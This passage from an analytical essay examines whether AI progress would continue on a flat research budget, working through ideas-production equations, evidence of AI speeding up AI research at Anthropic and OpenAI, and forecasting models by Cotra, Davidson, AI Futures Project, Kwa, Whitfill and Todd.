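A is algorithmic efficiency, so doubling A halves the training compute needed for a given level of ability. E is research input, including people and the compute they use for experiments, and k is a constant. The exponent l is below 1 if extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent b sets how much harder research gets as A rises, and is unrelated to the b in the pretraining formula.

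Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of k × E^l / A^b. If b is above zero, each improvement in A lowers that rate unless E grows enough to compensate. Steady exponential progress then requires exponentially growing research input.

To see what constant input would achieve, set today's efficiency to 1 and call its growth rate g. The formula becomes dA/dt = g × A^(1−b), and the solution after t years is

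A^b = 1 + b × g × t

Under this formula, progress keeps slowing but never stops. Suppose b is 1 and efficiency is now growing at a rate that would triple it every year, so g is ln 3, or about 1.10. With constant input, efficiency would be 12 times today's level after ten years, compared with 59,000 times if it had kept tripling. The formula also assumes that efficiency has no ceiling, and nobody knows whether that is true.

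### Research on a flat budget

If spending keeps growing at its recent rate, research input will grow too, and efficiency can keep tripling. But spending will probably stop growing that fast within about five years.

If spending stays constant, research input still grows, because chips get cheaper and the same money buys more experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. Suppose a third of the research budget pays people, the rest pays for compute, and each input is weighted by its share of the budget. If a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computation each year, research input grows 1.31-fold a year. With b and l both equal to 1, algorithmic progress gradually slows to that rate.

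The table shows how long a millionfold gain in effective compute would take on a constant budget, with chips improving 1.5-fold a year throughout.

| Assumption about algorithms | Years to a millionfold gain |
|---|---|
| They keep improving threefold a year | 9 |
| Progress slows, but cheaper chips allow more experiments | 18 |
| Progress slows, and only the constant number of researchers matters | 26 |
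| They stop improving | 34 |

Progress would be only slightly faster if research spending stayed a constant share of output. In an economy growing 3% a year, research input would grow by at most 3% a year, and rising salaries would absorb part of that.

Progress is much slower once chips stop improving, because a flat budget then buys a constant amount of research. If b is 1 and efficiency starts out growing at its present rate, a thousandfold gain in efficiency takes about 910 years. A claim with no deadline could still be true, but hardly anyone who makes it has such a long wait in mind.

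### How quickly do ideas get harder to find?

The best-known evidence comes from outside AI. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared research effort with results in several industries. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, held for decades, but each doubling eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

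Research effort therefore grew by roughly 7% a year over about 43 years. If l is 1, these figures imply that b is about 0.2. Although ideas became much harder to find, under the formula, keeping research at its early level for those 43 years would still have made chips about a thousand times denser. Density actually doubled every two years, which made chips about three million times denser.

Diminishing returns look steeper in AI, where inputs have grown much faster. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given pretraining result falls to about a third each year, which means efficiency roughly triples. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research input also grows about threefold a year, based on growth of two- to threefold in staff at the leading companies and about 3.3-fold in AI computing capacity. If l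 is 1, these equal growth rates imply that b is about 1.

Other estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts it at 10× a year when later stages of training are included. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimate 2.5× a year for pretraining at the largest scales and 1.5× at small ones. The table assumes that each rate came from research input that tripled every year, and shows what would happen if that input now stayed constant.

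| Past algorithmic progress | Implied b | Gain after ten years | Years to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× a year | 0.5 | 180× | 24 |
| 3× a year | 1 | 12× | 910 |
| 2.5× a year | 1.2 | 8× | 3,600 |
| 1.5× a year | 2.7 | 2.5× | over 100 million |

The range is so wide that these estimates can't settle whether flat research would be enough. They are also rather old, since companies have published little about their models' training compute since 2024.

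Better data on past growth would not fully solve the problem, because when input and efficiency both grow steadily, researchers can infer only the ratio of l to b. The table assumes that l is 1. If researchers duplicated so much work that l were 0.5, threefold progress would imply that b is also 0.5, and a thousandfold gain on a frozen budget would take 56 years instead of 910. The freeze would do less harm in this case because part of the earlier budget growth would have gone to duplicated work.

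### Gains that depend on scale

The estimates of 1.5× and 2.5× differ because Gundlach and colleagues could account for only a small part of the efficiency gain implied by previous work. That work had implied that algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations in small models and reviewed published results for others. Together, the innovations accounted for less than a hundredfold gain.

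Most of the remaining gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older type of neural network, with transformers. A transformer's loss falls faster than an LSTM's as training compute increases, so its advantage grows with scale. The switch therefore also improved the exponent of a scaling law, which most algorithmic improvements don't do.

If many improvements work only at large scale, algorithmic progress may depend on growth in compute. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either compute or algorithmic efficiency, whichever is smaller. With compute fixed at 100, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 multiplies capability by ten, but raising it further adds nothing. Under this formula, if compute stopped growing, better algorithms would eventually stop increasing capability.

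But companies may have found algorithms that work at large scale because those were the ones they needed. A company that expects ten times as much compute next year has little reason to perfect a method for today's budget. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a strong reason to look for ideas that work at a fixed scale, as university groups with few chips already do. Research with flat compute could therefore probably achieve more than past progress suggests, though nobody knows how much more.

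### Can more researchers make up for less compute?

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its 2024 research and development compute on final training runs. Most of the rest went to experiments. Once AI can do research, it becomes crucial whether more researchers could make progress without more experiments, because developers can copy an AI researcher much more easily than they can build data centers.

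If research input is the square root of labor times compute, a hundred times as much labor gives ten times as much research input, even with no extra compute. If research input is instead 2/(1/labor + 1/compute), with both starting at 1, a hundred times as much labor gives only 1.98 times as much research input, and no amount of labor can more than double it. Economists call labor and compute strong complements in this second case, because neither is much use without the other.

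In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out which case is closer to the truth by studying how AI companies changed their mix of staff and compute as relative prices changed. If one input can easily replace the other, companies should switch heavily toward whichever gets cheaper. They found that labor could replace compute fairly easily if useful experiments can stay small, but hardly at all if experiments have to grow with the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues regard the findings as inconclusive, and suggest that companies give teams random amounts of labor and compute and compare the results.

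In 2025, Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* argued that AI research would not speed itself up dramatically. It described research as much less orderly than optimizing a score, because researchers study data, develop intuitions and sometimes gamble on a large run. It also argued that companies have too little compute to let AI researchers run whatever experiments they want. According to the essay, AI would progress a great deal, but its progress would not obviously accelerate.

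A reader replied that this describes AI that only writes code, whereas in *AI 2027*, the forecast under discussion, AI eventually surpasses people at every part of research, including the messy parts. In that forecast, a company uses a fifth of its compute to run 200,000 copies of an AI researcher, each at 40 times human speed. The copies are equivalent to about 8 million human workers but make research only about 25 times faster. So even this very aggressive forecast assumes steeply diminishing returns to extra labor. The dispute is partly about how steeply returns diminish and partly about how soon AI can do every part of research.

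AI agents that do research also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers' agents cost up to $23,000 a day.

If labor can replace compute, a constant budget would buy more research every year as AI researchers became cheaper and better. That could offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If labor can't replace compute, AI researchers would soon learn all they could from the available experiments, and research would speed up only as fast as chips improved. Progress would continue in either case, but a flat budget would keep it near recent rates only in the first.

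### When AI improves AI

Cunningham and colleagues examine what it would take for AI progress to accelerate without growth in staff or compute, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Research effort improves algorithms, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. If the strengths of these three effects multiply to more than 1, each round of improvement leads to a larger one.

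Two of the strengths have rough estimates. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both grown about threefold a year, which gives a strength of 1. Capability rises by about 6.5 ECI points each time effective compute grows by a factor of e (2.72), or about 15 points for each tenfold increase. The loop therefore sustains itself if each ECI point raises research effort by about 15%, since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is roughly 1.

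The actual figure has probably been lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, studies had found no clear benefit from AI in software engineering. In a survey published in April 2026, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also expect each point to raise productivity more as models improve, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

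Even if the loop falls short of the threshold, moderate help from AI could be enough to keep research productive on a flat budget. At 9% a point, AI's growing help would offset more than half of the increase in difficulty, in effect lowering b from 1 to 0.44. With constant staff and compute, a thousandfold gain in efficiency would then take about 40 years instead of 910. If the true gain in productivity was twofold, it would take about 180 years. The 40-year and 180-year estimates assume that each point keeps adding the same percentage over the next 45 points, far beyond the range measured so far.

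AI's help with research could also run out. Suppose that two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the cost of that process to zero, overall efficiency would only double, and further progress would depend on people improving the other one. Cunningham (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, argues that agents do best where they can test ideas cheaply, such as in finding better prompts. Pretraining is harder because testing whether a change works at scale is expensive. AI might also get much better at optimizing algorithms but improve far less at work that has no clear test.

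In a July note on the research, METR (2026) called the estimates very loose and said the most uncertain link was the effect of more capable models on the pace of algorithmic progress. It found no overwhelming evidence for any particular bottleneck and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Has research at Anthropic sped up?

METR has had more access to a leading company's research than any other outsider whose findings are public. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, where they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October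 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of ECI, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. The result also depends partly on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.

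METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. But METR thinks other factors contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. One may have been reasoning models, which Epoch AI found to be improving two to three times as fast as other models. METR's baseline begins almost a year before Anthropic released its first reasoning model, so the comparison may partly be between reasoning models and other models.

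Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. According to Mowshowitz, the redactions include METR's analysis of bottlenecks, which would be most useful for judging whether progress can continue on a flat budget. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR took no payment from Anthropic, and its judgment deserves some weight. But the published test scores alone are consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling.

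The risk report that Anthropic published in August described a significant but less than twofold speed-up from AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the more informative private version had a central estimate just below 2 and described exceeding 2 as plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

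If AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace. If labor and experimental compute matter equally, labor would then have to become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises the current figure to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar gain of roughly twelvefold, though they may overestimate it.

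A true doubling would be evidence against the strictest compute bottleneck. If unlimited labor could at most double research input, AI's help would barely be enough for the low end of Cotra's range. But the assessment can't show how long the faster pace would last on a flat budget, because Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year at the time. Cotra's reasoning also implies that AI's help has to keep growing to maintain the new pace.

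### Why completed tasks are not the same as progress

OpenAI has published more detail than Anthropic about the work its agents do. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, without human help, the agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

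These are large gains in seven months, but they don't mean that research is moving twice as fast. Suppose a project takes ten weeks: three to write code, five to run experiments and two to decide what to try and what the results mean. If agents did all the coding instantly, the project would still take seven weeks, so research would be only about 1.4 times as fast. The success rates also depend on which tasks researchers give the agents, so the rates can rise as researchers learn what agents are good at, even if the models don't change.

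Counting the agents' work has similar problems. In September, OpenAI's research organization ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human workday. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, points out that this measures how long the agents ran, and that they could run for days without discovering anything. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) acknowledges that research has many potential bottlenecks and that overall progress will probably grow more slowly than such figures.

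Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. METR (2026) gives several reasons why the total value of that code may have grown much less than its volume. AI may use more lines to do the same job, and engineers may now write less valuable programs that were not worth the effort before.

Asking researchers how much AI helps them doesn't solve the problem either. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers and asked separately about speed and value, because people may do tasks faster without doing more useful work. Respondents reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, well below the fourfold gain Anthropic's staff reported. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how it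 framed the questions.

A more direct test is whether AI can make the decisions that researchers make. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of people and AI in choosing what to do next in AI research. Claude models released in 2025 beat the human researcher half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. However, Anthropic tested its own models, and choosing a good next step is easier than choosing a new research direction. If AI eventually makes the larger decisions well too, a shortage of human researchers would no longer hold back progress. Under a flat budget, the main limit would be the number of experiments the available chips could run.

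## Forecasting models built on spending

Several forecasters have combined estimates of spending, chips and algorithms into models that predict when AI will reach some goal. Most of these models compare two quantities. One is the effective compute that a developer can afford in year t:

E(t) = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

The other is the threshold, T, the effective compute that the goal requires. AI reaches the goal in the first year when E(t) is at least T. Nobody knows T, so forecasters spread their probability over many possible values.

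The date depends on how fast all three factors grow. The chance of ever reaching the goal depends only on E_max, the most effective compute that anyone will ever be able to afford:

P(S | C) = P(T ≤ E_max)

If a forecaster puts 80% of the probability on thresholds below 10^37 FLOP, and E_max is 10^37 FLOP, the eventual chance of superhuman AI is 80%, whether developers reach that level in 10 years or 200. Faster spending raises that chance only if it also raises E_max. If effective compute can grow forever, the eventual chance is by assumption 100%, minus the probability the forecaster gives to no amount of compute being enough.

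### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra circulated a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. TAI stands for "transformative AI", by which she meant a model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This goal is vaguer than superhuman AI and may be easier to reach. According to a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, Cotra treated the brain as proof that some amount of computing can produce general intelligence, then estimated that amount in six ways, which she called anchors.

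The lifetime anchor is the amount of computing a brain does between birth and age 32. The evolution anchor is the amount done by all nervous systems since the first neurons, assuming about 10^21 animals at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm. The other four anchors estimate the computing needed to train a model that does about as much computing per second as the brain. In the genome anchor, the model has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

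The three neural network anchors use the ratio of parameters to computing found in existing networks. They differ in horizon length, the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has helped. Short horizons last up to about 17 minutes, medium ones up to 12 days, and long ones up to 32 years. Longer horizons make training far more expensive, because the model needs a huge number of training samples and each one takes longer.

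The table treats each anchor as a single number, though Cotra gave each a wide range.

| Anchor | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight | Eventual chance if compute tops out here | Eventual chance if this much compute has failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 5% | 89% |
| Short horizon | 10^32 | 15% | 20% | 88% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% | 30% | 86% |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 60% | 75% |
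| Long horizon | 10^37 | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 90% | 0% |

Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor is much too low. The last column shows how that 10% matters more as developers fail with larger amounts of compute, assuming they can keep buying more. If 10^37 FLOP turned out not to be enough, anchors with 80% of the weight would be wrong. The evolution anchor and the possibility that every anchor is too low would then be equally likely, and the eventual chance of success would be 50%. Each failed increase in compute would therefore count against the claim that continued spending eventually works, even though the claim has no deadline.

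To estimate when each amount would become affordable, Cotra assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025 until it reached 1% of the output of the largest economy. The price of computing would halve every two and a half years and level off after falling a millionfold. Algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor. Under these assumptions, the chance of transformative AI was about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The reserve accounts for 10 points of the remaining 22%, and the other 12 points cover cases in which the required compute is still too expensive in 2100.

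In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky estimated that training a model ten times the size of a human brain on the hardest human tasks would cost about a million trillion dollars with 2021 technology. Prices would have had to fall about a million-fold for a $1 trillion budget to cover it.

Newer figures suggest how much compute a flat budget might eventually buy. The run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP that Sevilla's team considered feasible by 2030 would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, roughly 1% of US output. If algorithms improve threefold a year from 2020 to 2030, that run would be equivalent to about 10^34 FLOP with 2020 methods. If spending then stays flat, algorithms stop improving, and computing becomes 200 times cheaper as chips approach the estimated limit on their efficiency, the same budget would buy the equivalent of about 2 × 10^36 FLOP, enough for anchors with 60% of the weight.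 A further fourfold gain from algorithms would raise this to 80%, but reaching the evolution anchor would take a gain of about 40,000-fold instead of fourfold.

### Which inputs were wrong

Cotra's dates now look too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) uses John Crox's comparison of her inputs with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. She was close on spending and the price of computing, but she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold a year.

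Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, but they improved by about 200%. She had relied mainly on a study that found the compute needed for an image classifier to match AlexNet, a 2012 program, had halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimize for a goal nobody has reached. Astral Codex Ten explains that matching AlexNet had become an easy task with little left to improve, while methods for the hardest tasks were improving much faster. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other input.

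The mistake moved the date by decades but changed the eventual chance much less, because faster algorithmic progress mostly means that the same thresholds are reached sooner. It raises the eventual chance only if the total improvement in algorithms is also larger.

Astral Codex Ten points out that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, so keeping only the most plausible anchor would barely change the model's dates. But the highest anchors largely determine the chance of eventual success, since developers may never be able to afford that much compute.

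So far, developers have clearly passed only the lifetime anchor. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. Because algorithms had become three times as efficient each year since 2020, that was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods, or ten times the anchor's central estimate. Grok 4 did not transform the world, but Cotra gave this anchor only 5% of the weight, so this hardly changes her overall forecast.

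### Letting AI speed up the research

Cotra's model leaves out the effect of AI on AI research. Tom Davidson added it in 2023 in a compute-centric model of AI "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from doing some of the work to doing all of it. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that Davidson kept Cotra's method for estimating the threshold, then divided research on software and hardware into many tasks. He estimated how much effective compute AI would need to do 20% of the tasks, and how much more to do all of them. As AI takes over more tasks, research effort grows, and the model uses an ideas production function to calculate how much that effort improves algorithms.

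Davidson's model originally predicted AGI in 2040, according to AI Futures Project, or in 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten. With newer data on compute and algorithms, the same model predicts AGI around 2030.

In such a model, the effect of slower spending depends heavily on when it happens. If budgets stop growing before AI can do much of the research, progress depends on human researchers and cheaper chips, whereas after that point AI can supply much of the extra effort. A flat budget could therefore be enough to reach a high threshold if AI passes a lower one first.

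GATE, a model that Epoch AI released in 2025, uses the same approach to the threshold and gives a date of 2034 with its median inputs. It also includes AI's effects on the wider economy, so growth from AI can increase funding for AI if the world spends a constant share of output on it, but not if the world spends a constant amount.

### A threshold based on coding

AI Futures Project now uses trends in what AI can do to set its threshold instead of the brain, arguing that these trends are now better evidence. Its model extends METR's time horizon trend until AI can complete coding tasks of some required length, then calculates how much effective compute this would take. The group still thinks brain-based forecasts have a surprisingly good record, though the robotics researcher Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI for 2010 and later changed this to 2040.

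At that threshold, an "Automated Coder" could replace a company's entire coding staff. The model then predicts how quickly AI would match the best people at choosing and interpreting experiments, a skill the group calls research taste. A later milestone is AI at least as good as the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to superhuman AI but excludes physical work. The group calls the model's conversion from research ability to general ability very rough.

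Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, wonders whether one month at 80% reliability would be enough or whether it would take 100 years. The gap between the two is about ten doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, ten doublings take a little over three years, so the uncertainty hardly matters to someone who expects rapid growth to continue. If growth slowed to one doubling every two years, the same ten doublings would take 20 years.

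When the group lowered its projections for compute and staff at the leading company, its median date for a very capable AI coder became only about a year later, but the new projections still had both inputs growing.

The model's later stages are more informative about flat budgets. Suppose AI has fully automated research, and its research taste is the only thing still improving. With the median inputs, each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes 20% longer than the last. If the first doubling takes a year, ten take about 26 years. In 38% of simulations, each doubling is faster than the last. If the first still takes a year and each one after it takes 30% less time than the one before, ten take just over three years. So on a flat budget, full automation of research might quickly lead to AI that is far better than people, or to decades of slowing progress. Some of the group's simulations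 do slow down in this way and need more compute to reach superintelligence.

The forecasters don't fully trust their model. Eli Lifland's version has a 90th percentile of 2062 for the Automated Coder, but his own forecast puts it at 2085, partly to allow for unknown mistakes and a shortage of data. Kokotajlo gives a 6% chance that there is still no AGI in 2050. The group also says it would not confidently extend the time horizon trend for thirty years, because a trend that has lasted only a few years may not last much longer. The model is therefore more useful for predicting the next few years than for judging whether continued spending would eventually produce superhuman AI.

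### Kwa's eight-parameter model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and changing one of them can move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa replaces it with a model that has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons. In slightly different notation, its equations are

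dS/dt = k × (L/(1 − f))^a × C^c × S^(1−b)

f = 1 / (1 + (H/(C × S))^v)

S is the efficiency of algorithms, C is compute, L is the number of human researchers, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so when AI can do 90% of all the tasks, each remaining one gets ten times as many people. The exponents a and c set the returns to labor and compute, b sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, and k sets the present rate of progress.

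The threshold, H, is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. Kwa sets it by assuming that AI could do between 25% and 50% of the tasks in January 2026. Going from 50% to 99% takes 99^(1/v) times as much effective compute. Kwa puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2, which means an increase of between about 1,000-fold and 240 million-fold. If effective compute grows 11-fold a year, that would take three to eight years.

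The median simulation reaches 99% in 2032, even though Kwa assumes that growth in compute and the number of researchers will slow. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then its yearly growth falls gradually from 2-fold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058. The number of researchers doubles each year until 2029 and grows by 10% a year after that. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless people deliberately slow progress or it stalls.

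But his "wall" is close to what many skeptics expect. He describes it as slower growth in compute and staff around 2030, no design breakthroughs, and companies finding no new ways to use their resources. His equations can also be used to calculate what would happen if the inputs stopped growing altogether. The table uses the middle of each parameter's range unless it gives another value.

| Inputs after January 2026 | Years to 99% automation |
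|---|---|
| Compute and staff grow as Kwa projects | about 7 |
| Constant staff and budget, with chips improving 1.5-fold a year | about 14 |
| Constant staff and compute, with b at its lowest value of 0.3 | about 90 |
| Constant staff and compute, with b at 0.65 | nearly 6,000 |

While chips keep improving, a flat budget therefore only doubles the wait. Once they stop, the wait depends almost entirely on how quickly ideas get harder to find (b), which is one of the least certain numbers in the model.

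The table also shows that AI eventually reaches 99% in every case. The equations rule out permanent failure for any positive inputs, because S never stops growing and f approaches 100% as S grows. Kwa says he built the model in about 15 hours and took most of its values from other models and informed guesses. He designed it to estimate a date, and it provides no evidence on whether AI can learn to do every research task.

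### What slower growth in compute does to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, studied the effect of slower growth directly. They start with two equations. In the first, the time horizon, Y, is some function of effective compute, which is algorithmic efficiency, A, times training compute, C. The second is the ideas production function from research economics, with compute for experiments, E, as the only research input:

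Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt = k × A^(1−b) × E^l

Let γ be the percentage by which the horizon grows when effective compute grows by 1%. The growth rate of the horizon is then γ times the combined growth rates of A and C. If E grows steadily, A eventually settles at a growth rate of l/b times that of E, because faster growth would make ideas harder to find more quickly than the extra experiments could offset. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of total research compute, they both grow at the same rate, g, and

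growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + l/b) × g

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon and compute each grew at a roughly constant rate. Under these equations, γ must then have been constant too. If it stays constant, the horizon's growth rate will remain proportional to that of compute, so halving compute's growth rate would also halve the horizon's.

Whitfill and colleagues tested this with two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but share nearly the same algorithms, so differences in their time horizons should come mostly from compute. For most of the comparisons, the researchers estimated the horizons from benchmark scores. If γ is constant, a plot of the logarithm of the horizon against the logarithm of compute should be a straight line with the same slope for both families.

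A single slope explained 90.6% of the variation within the groups of data points. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, perhaps because Meta had trained Llama models of every size on the same text, which uses compute inefficiently for large models. After the team adjusted for this using the Chinchilla formula, the figure rose to 94.9%. This fits the theory well over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, but the 30 data points come from only two model families. A curve that gradually flattens fits slightly better, at 97.2%.

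The team then applied the result to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. A one-month time horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability it is delayed by seven years. Harder goals are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown. If growth halves in 2028, a goal one year away at that point is delayed by one year, and a goal ten years away is delayed by ten. If γ falls as models get larger, as the flattening curve suggests, the delays are longer still, and a one-week horizon would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

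Their estimates, with γ at 0.454 and l/b at 0.95, imply that the horizon grows 0.885 times as fast as compute. If compute quadruples each year, the horizon doubles about every seven months, which matches the long-run trend. If spending stays flat and chips improve 1.5-fold a year, the horizon doubles about every 23 months. At that rate, it would grow from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours to a working month of 167 hours in a little over seven years.

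But if chips could improve only 200-fold in total, the horizon would grow only about 110-fold under the formula, to roughly 1,300 hours, or eight months of full-time work. Whether that is enough for superhuman AI depends on the threshold. The formula is probably too pessimistic in this case, because it assumes that algorithms have settled at their long-run growth rate. In the underlying equation, algorithms keep improving after compute stops growing, though more and more slowly, so the horizon would end up somewhat above 1,300 hours.

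A more important omission is AI's own contribution to research. Whitfill and colleagues treat compute as the only research input, which rules out AI systems doing research that speeds up progress on the same chips. They acknowledge this, and their result applies only until such a feedback loop begins. When they added human researchers to the model, halving the growth of compute still cut the growth of the horizon by about 45%, so the addition made little difference. In July 2026, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham published an entry in METR's *Notes* on the missing feedback from AI to research.

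There is some evidence against strict proportionality. The time horizon has been doubling nearly twice as fast since 2024, but growth in the leading companies' compute has not sped up to match. The recent growth in reinforcement learning could explain the difference, even if AI researchers contributed nothing to it. In that case the faster pace may be temporary, and the proportional rule could still be a good guide to the long run.

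### Transformative by 2030, or slower?

Benjamin Todd argues that the expected slowdown makes the next few years unusually important. In *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which he updated in October 2026 for the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, he writes that AI will probably either reach AGI by around 2030 or start to improve much more slowly. He defines AGI as a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than people.

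Todd first argues that because AI already takes up about half of TSMC's most advanced production capacity, growth will depend on new factories after one more doubling. Those factories need lithography machines, which print the circuits and come only from ASML. He thinks ASML might be able to support only 20% annual growth in world chip production from 2029. If chips also become 30% more efficient each year, computing power would grow by a little over 50% a year, whereas it now at least triples each year. Progress that used to take two years would take three to five.

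The number of research staff can't keep multiplying either. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in March 2025, and a few more tenfold increases would exhaust the supply of qualified people. If growth in staff and compute both slowed dramatically, Todd thinks progress that would have taken two years could take five to seven. He describes a race in which AI has to earn enough to pay for the next round of training before that round becomes unaffordable, and has to become useful in research before companies run out of people to hire.

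The conditional claim assumes that the money continues, which removes part of this race. It also has no deadline, so the important question is whether slowing progress eventually stops. Suppose that AI has a 10% chance of reaching the goal this year, and that each year it fails, the chance halves for the next year. The chance of ever succeeding is only about 19%, because the later chances shrink too quickly to add much. If the yearly chance instead fell to 2% and stayed there, the chance of success within a century would be 87%.

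Todd's figures are much closer to the second case. If progress slows to a third of its earlier pace, each year covers a third as much of the range where the threshold might be, so the hazard rate also falls to about a third. It keeps falling toward zero only if effective compute levels off or developers have already tried most of the plausible thresholds. A slowdown around 2030 would therefore delay superhuman AI without making it much less likely, provided that chips or algorithms kept improving long afterward.

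Todd expects most bottlenecks to delay AGI rather than prevent it. If nobody imposes a major pause, he gives about a 40% chance of transformative AI in the next few years and a 30% chance of a slower path that reaches it before 2036. The other 30% includes a future in which AI stays poor at long, badly defined work for decades. He warns that these figures can move by 25 points from one day to the next. Taken at face value, they imply at least a 70% chance that transformative AI eventually arrives, since some of the remaining 30% could include a later arrival.

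Todd also expects progress to continue because when one way of improving AI has started to run out, researchers have found another, as they did with reasoning models in 2024. He counts a new source of progress every year or two and a more fundamental advance about every ten years. But these discoveries came while compute and staff were growing quickly, so researchers might make fewer of them on a flat budget.

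### The threshold is an assumption

None of these forecasters could measure the threshold. Cotra estimated it from the brain, and Davidson and Epoch AI reused her approach. AI Futures Project estimated it from coding tasks, and Kwa simplified that group's model. Because the models share so many assumptions, their agreement on dates in the early 2030s is much weaker evidence than agreement among independent methods would be.

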